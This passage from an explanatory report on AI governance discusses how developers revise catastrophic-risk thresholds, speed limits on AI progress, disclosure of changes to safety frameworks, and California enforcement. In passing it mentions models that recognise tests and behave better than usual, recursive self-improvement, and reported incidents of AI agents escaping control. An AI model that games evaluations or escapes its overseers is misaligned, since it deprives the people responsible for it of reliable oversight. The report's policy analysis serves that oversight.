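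Tightening a threshold already takes less evidence than loosening it, largely because missing a danger does more harm than being too strict. At the earlier nine-to-one ratio between these harms, the stricter threshold is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. Under that same cut-off, a rise from 5% to 12% is enough to tighten the threshold, but a fall from 40% to 15% is not enough to loosen it. Requiring the probability to fall to 2% before loosening would count the harm of a missed danger twice.

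Developers also have an interest in looser limits. Having someone independent repeat the decisive test is a better safeguard than a stricter cut-off, because an optimistic developer can always estimate a lower probability. Evidence for loosening a limit should come from a current model, in a trial large enough to detect a meaningful effect, with checks on whether the model recognised that it was being tested. A competitor's release shouldn't count as evidence of safety. Several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

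A developer could tighten a threshold provisionally on the first credible evidence of greater risk and set a date for a full review, when it would have to justify the change again or withdraw it. The threshold shouldn't loosen automatically on that date, since a lack of new evidence doesn't make the model safer.

### Step 6: Check whether the revision was right

When a developer revises a threshold, it should write down what it expects to happen, with a probability and a date, so that it can check smaller predictions instead of waiting for a catastrophe to show whether the threshold was right. For example, it might give a 90% chance that the next model will fail at 40-hour tasks, or that its safeguards will block fewer than 1% of legitimate requests.

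A simple way to score forecasts is to average (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a developer makes ten predictions at 90% and only six come true, it scores 0.33. That is worse than if it had said 50% every time, so it should widen its safety margins.

The early-warning level needs the same check. A developer that relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate would have set its warning at 48-hour tasks, expecting six months' notice before models could complete 80-hour tasks. At the rate AISI estimated three months later, it would get only about three and a half months. The developer would have to lower the warning level or respond faster.

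Accidents mainly reveal thresholds that were too lax, so a developer has to look deliberately for those that were too strict. Trials that measure how much an AI model helps novices can reveal these. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the trial results with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the risk model. The AI model in the trial may be obsolete by the time the results arrive, but the comparison still tests the method that the developer will use to set the next threshold.

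### A threshold on the rate of progress

All these steps take time, so the procedure fails if models improve faster than people can review them. Anterola and colleagues propose a separate threshold for that danger, which a developer would cross if, for at least three months, AI progressed at least five times faster than its past trend.

They derived it from the existing thresholds for AI research at OpenAI (five times the usual rate for several months) and Anthropic (double the rate over a year). A year at double the rate produces two years of progress, one more than usual. Three months at five times the rate produce 15 months of progress, which is also one year more than usual. Google DeepMind's threshold requires only a substantial acceleration, so it is compatible with either figure.

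To measure progress, the researchers use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compare a company's newest frontier model with one it released at least three months earlier:

r = (new score − old score) / time between releases

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least 5 × r₀, where r₀ is the trend in a fixed past period, such as 2024. The period has to stay fixed because steady acceleration would otherwise raise r₀ as well, and r / r₀ might never reach five.

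Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and 134 days later, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on the same scale. That increase equals 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 for the company's earlier models. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

A fivefold rate is too high to be the only limit. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing it. A safer threshold would be one extra year of progress accumulated over any 12 months, which both companies' definitions imply. At the pace of Mythos, Anthropic would reach that total in about seven months.

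The rate threshold also detects acceleration late, because a model can't speed up the research that produced it. By the time a model's score shows an acceleration, the company can already use that model to go faster. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay because they want a minimum that every company could agree to. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. The acceleration might also come from more computing power rather than from AI doing research, but the researchers argue that faster progress deserves extra safeguards whatever the cause, because it leaves less time to adapt defences against every other risk.

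Whether an acceleration exceeds a fivefold limit could depend on the measure used. METR found a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which would be well above the limit, but broader measures of capability didn't show the same break. A developer that chose its measure after seeing both results could pick the one that gave the result it wanted.

### Limits and waiting periods proposed in late 2026

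A rate threshold can detect an acceleration but doesn't slow it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models develops the next without people taking part (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

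Under a proposed speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a regulator could extend the wait, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use a model for safety research if it has found the model safe. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

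The wait gives staff time to study a model before it influences its successor. But if testing and response take six months, a 60-day wait covers only a third of that time and a 14-day wait less than a tenth, so a developer would still need an early-warning level.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by this estimate his waiting period would provide about a third of a year. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but wherever companies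 release models in quick succession, researchers can fall back on a model that is nearly as good.

Other critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. If six more generations of models separated today's AI from a critical level, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, and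 they can't resolve that by choosing the length of a waiting period.

Like a purely calendar-based review, a fixed wait can end before staff have learned enough. Anthropic could treat the 14 days as a minimum and end the wait only once the model has passed named tests.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would need adequate safeguards before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to loosen a limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor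 a model, but it hasn't specified the first limit or what would count as passing. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the proposal would have stopped any model so far.

A limit set relative to human ability can also drift, because people who work with AI tools can do more each year. The permitted level could then rise even if safety methods didn't improve. OpenAI could prevent this by using human ability at a fixed date as the baseline, as it does when it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A limit that rises with confidence in safety should also be lowered when that confidence drops, for instance if models become harder to monitor.

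Both companies want rules for the whole industry, because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. An earlier proposal, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, would have a company commit to a maximum safe speed but let it go faster to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". If every company considers its rivals less cautious, they can all use this exception, so someone other than the companies has to decide when it applies.

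Legislation would remove the need for an exception, but a legal threshold can also become outdated. David Sacks, a former White House official for AI, objected that Anthropic's draft bill would cover models trained with 10²⁵ calculations, according to InfoQ. He put today's frontier at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, and said the rules would burden small companies that Amodei had promised to spare. Lawmakers could instead set the limit at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that it rose as training runs grew. A model could then fall outside the law because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though the first model was no less dangerous.

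## Approving and publishing changes to AI thresholds

A looser capability threshold lets a developer release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions. The same developer usually writes the threshold, decides when to change it and runs the tests. Without an independent decision-maker, outsiders can contest a change only if they know about it, and most learn about it from the developer.

### What developers disclose about their revisions

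In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much they could learn this way. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the changelogs, marked-up copies and blog posts in which the developers described their revisions. Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment might be a promise to test models every six months.

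A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firm the wording was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The developers clearly announced 140 of them. They partly announced another 134, mentioning the commitment or its type but not how it had changed. Microsoft, for instance, reported "adjusting the update cadence" when it moved its framework reviews from every six months to every twelve. The developers did not mention the remaining 118. For example, in its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to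 its models for testing. The 2025 version made outside testing discretionary, but none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned this change.

Developers did not mention 30% of the changes in their accounts, by Zhu's lenient standard. The figure rises to 64% under the strict standard, which also counts partly announced changes as undisclosed.

Zhu also found that 75% of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48%. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another.

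Under the strict standard, developers failed to disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. These figures fall to 33% and 30% under the lenient standard. Developers therefore left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings but described them more vaguely. The vague wording could come from a wish to hide bad news or from staff writing about the improvements they worked on. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

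### How reliable the figures are

Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding. One model first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu individually checked 244 of its decisions and a sample of the rest. The same model then coded them all three more times without seeing the earlier answers. Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes, had fresh copies of the model code them again, and settled the remaining differences.

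After this review, the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%. Most corrections changed "unmentioned" to "partly announced", and the two labels count the same under the strict standard. The 64% figure is therefore the more robust of the two.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed with Zhu about 76% of the time on whether a developer had announced a change, partly announced it or left it out. After correcting for chance, that agreement is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Anthropic's policy was also among the documents studied, and agreement between the Claude models would not reveal any bias they share.

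The result also depends on the unit counted, because a developer that rewrites one section might change five commitments and describe them in a single sentence. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict figure fell to 49% and the lenient one to 20%.

### When a weaker commitment is a correct recalibration

The other four pairs came from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which published no account of its revisions. In December 2025, xAI's framework allowed the release of a model only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. Within six months, xAI had replaced this limit with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". Zhu coded this as a weakening because outsiders could check the old condition against a test score but cannot check the new one.

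The change could still have been right. A limit of one in two was lax, since a model that answered dishonestly 49% of the time would have passed. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual, or its score might be a poor measure of whether people could keep control of it. The published texts are consistent with two explanations. xAI may have found such a problem and adopted several stricter internal tests, in which case its operational threshold improved and its tolerance stayed the same or fell. Or it may have dropped the number because a new model was going to fail, in which case it accepted more risk.

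"Weakened" in Zhu's study therefore describes a commitment's wording, not the danger. EIOPA's 41% cut to Romania's earthquake factor would also count as a weakening because it lets insurers hold less capital, even though the tolerance remained a 1-in-200-year loss. The difference is that EIOPA published the old factor, the new one and the method, so anyone can check whether it accepted more risk.

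### The legal duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has regulated revisions to AI risk thresholds since January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

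SB 53 doesn't define a material modification or require anyone to approve one. Since the deadline for explaining a modification falls after the change, a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model under it the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model, but readers might not yet know that the threshold used in the assessment had changed.

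Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes the framework's commitments enforceable, but it also gives a developer a reason to loosen a commitment it is about to break. The law offers some protection against dishonest justifications for such a change, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

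From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, which includes the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Only the legislature can change the definition, so the legal limit could be years old even when the estimate is current, as with EIOPA's factors.

According to Zhu, companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must give each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu objects that a developer can meet this duty to explain changes, like California's, with a line such as Microsoft's about its "update cadence".

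These duties may also fail to cover the document that sets the thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI designated a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California law. It kept the Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical thresholds, as its own policy. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog and justifications within 30 days of a material update to the new document, but it could argue that this rule doesn't apply if it changes only the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Zhu found that it listed the changes in four versions but that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody outside the company could check the list.

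### Enforcement by December 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change OpenAI's practices.

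OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Advocacy groups also treated the problem as industry-wide when they sued five developers, including OpenAI, under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in, then describes incidents at other companies.

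Both suits centre on AI agents that escaped control. If the state wins, the ruling could establish that developers are liable for misleading safety promises, which would give their frameworks more weight. It probably wouldn't settle what counts as a material modification or how detailed a justification has to be. A case about those questions could come later, since the California Attorney General said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

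### The case for a list of changes

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. Readers need to know what changed in a framework before they can judge the developer's justification for changing it.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite shows the difference. The company explained the rewrite in more than 14,000 words, yet by Zhu's strict standard readers could not identify 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, Anthropic announced that it would publish risk reports every three to six months, but didn't mention that it had dropped an older rule requiring a full assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. This change matters a great deal if models improve quickly, because the new schedule doesn't depend on their progress.

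The statistics give the proposal only modest support. Across the eight pairs, developers that published more separate items tended to leave fewer changes undisclosed (a rank correlation of −0.58), while word count was more weakly correlated (−0.24). But larger revisions need more items, and the correlation is only −0.13 when items are counted per material change. Disclosure also didn't improve after SB 53 took effect. The share of changes left undisclosed was 60% in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones, though three of the later ones came from companies with no revision in the earlier group.

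A stronger reason is that a complete list omits no changes. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of most of its revisions since 2025, though not of the 2026 rewrite. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two of them unclear. But a marked-up copy gives a corrected typo the same prominence as a new threshold, and it doesn't explain whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker.

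Preparing a list of changes takes little time. If staff needed an hour to describe and check each change, the 86 changes in Anthropic's rewrite would take one person about two weeks. Security is a harder problem because a public note that a company no longer guards against a certain kind of theft could help a thief. SB 53 already lets developers redact such details if they describe, as far as security permits, what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

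The most serious drawback of requiring developers to list changes is that they might promise less. A company that has to announce every weakened commitment can avoid embarrassment by writing "may consider" instead of "will" from the start. The requirement therefore needs a minimum standard for what a framework must contain. SB 53 sets only a basic one, which requires developers to describe how they define their thresholds but lets them choose any threshold.

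### Who can approve or contest a change

At OpenAI, executives and senior safety, security and legal staff can propose changes to the governance framework, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to the safety committee of its parent foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, but doesn't specify whether either body can block an update.

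Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because competitors' models already pose a similar risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

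The trustees are more independent than executives, but their powers cover reports on models. Anthropic's public log does not list a veto over threshold changes among those powers. If the Trust objected that a model was too close to a limit, a veto would let it stop the company from moving the limit in response.

Outside reviewers have a smaller role. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report only if it has redacted the report significantly and the model is "highly capable". A highly capable model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields that affect international security. A third party also checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outside experts.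 Zhu adds that an auditor who works from the current text will treat any undisclosed change as part of the baseline, so auditors should also receive the previous version.

Employees often learn of a threshold change before outsiders do. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. But loosening a threshold is not in itself a violation, so an employee who objects may have to show that the change creates a specific and substantial danger to the public.

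Governments can mostly act only after a company has revised its thresholds. California can sue, but SB 53 gives it no power to approve a revision. The EU's AI Office receives every update from the companies that have signed the Code, so it could make Zhu's comparison itself and ask about each weakened threshold.

Advance approval could take six months, as it can for insurers' models, but not every change would need it. A developer could tighten a threshold immediately and report it afterwards. To loosen one, it would first need the agreement of people who don't profit from the result, such as the Trust or an outside panel, and the old limit would stay in force until they decided. A 30-day deadline for their decision would limit how long users wait under an unnecessary restriction. A change that is stricter in one respect and looser in another should also need advance approval, because otherwise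 developers could avoid it by adding a minor tightening to each loosening.

### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

Several frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards because of what its competitors do. Anthropic's 2023 policy limited this to an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer's work was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company broadened the clause to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added its own clause in 2025, and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 allowed the company to consider how much a model adds to the risk from competitors' models.

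Williams and Freund explain that before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, the company began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt some of the stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, which is the only one of these provisions that uses competition to raise standards.

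Such clauses exist for two main reasons. First, a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. Second, Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops while others continue will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real. They were mostly critical of the rewrite at first, but concluded that an open change was better than leaving in place a promise to pause that the company was unlikely to honour. They also point out that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, as Amodei did later in the year.

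Whether a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards depends on whether the developer limits the risk it adds or the total risk. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.2%, and releasing a model without safeguards would raise it to 1.2%. A rival then releases a similar model without safeguards, which raises the chance to 1.1%. Most attackers now have what they need, so a second such model would add only 0.1 percentage points. A developer that limits the risk it adds to 0.5 percentage points can now release its model without safeguards, but one that requires the total to stay below 1% cannot, because the total is already 1.1%.

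A limit on added risk also allows total risk to rise. If five developers in turn each add 10% to the existing risk, the total rises by 61%. The developer itself judges whether its rival's safeguards are adequate, often with little information, and has a commercial reason to decide that they aren't. Williams and Freund warn that such a clause creates an incentive to argue that the added risk is small even when it isn't.

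A clause that lets a developer relax a safeguard because of a competitor is easier to defend if the developer must publish its evidence about the competitor, get approval from people with no financial interest, and restore the safeguard once the competitor improves. The developer should also report both the total risk and the part it adds. Anthropic's risk reports cover both, so the company can say publicly that the industry's overall risk is too high while it continues to release models.

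### A revision notice

The form below would let an outsider check most of what this section has discussed. Larkfield, its models and its trial are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document and dates | Larkfield Safety Framework, version 4 to version 5. Published 1 March 2027, in force from 31 March |
| Old text | We will restrict laboratory advice from any model that scores 70% or more on our written biology test. |
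| New text | We will restrict laboratory advice from any model that scores 70% or more, unless a trial shows that fewer than 20% of novices succeed with its help. |
| Direction | Looser |
| What changed | The test. The hazard estimate is the same, and so is the tolerance: no meaningful help to novices beyond the tools of 2021 |
| Evidence | Trial with 400 novices in January 2027. With Model 4, 12% succeeded (95% interval: 8% to 17%). With 2021 tools, 10% did |
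| Evidence against | The trial left out trained biologists and automated laboratories. A small benefit remains possible |
| Effect on current models | Model 4 scored 78%. It needs restrictions under the old text but not under the new one |
| Changes since the last full review | One, also looser: tests every four months instead of every three |
| Role of competitors | None |
| Decision | Proposed by the head of safety. An outside laboratory ran the trial. Three trustees without shares approved the change by two votes to one; the third wanted a larger trial |
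| Limits | Each new model needs its own trial. Until then, the 70% rule applies |
| Prediction | 90% chance that a repeat trial by September 2027 finds a success rate below 17% |
| Redactions | The laboratory tasks, because they could help an attacker |
| Other material changes | None |

The notice gives critics something specific to dispute. Larkfield says its tolerance hasn't changed, but the new text would permit a model that raised novices' success rate from 10% to 19%. A critic could reasonably call that meaningful help, in which case Larkfield has loosened its tolerance as well as its test. The company could respond by lowering the limit to 15%, but the trial's interval extends to 17%, so Model 4 would keep its restrictions until a larger trial gave a more precise result.

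A corrected reference or a clearer sentence needs only a line in the list of changes, not a notice this detailed. A developer that tightens a threshold in an emergency could publish the old text, the new text and the reason on the first day and complete the rest of the notice within 30 days, so that writing it doesn't delay the tighter threshold.
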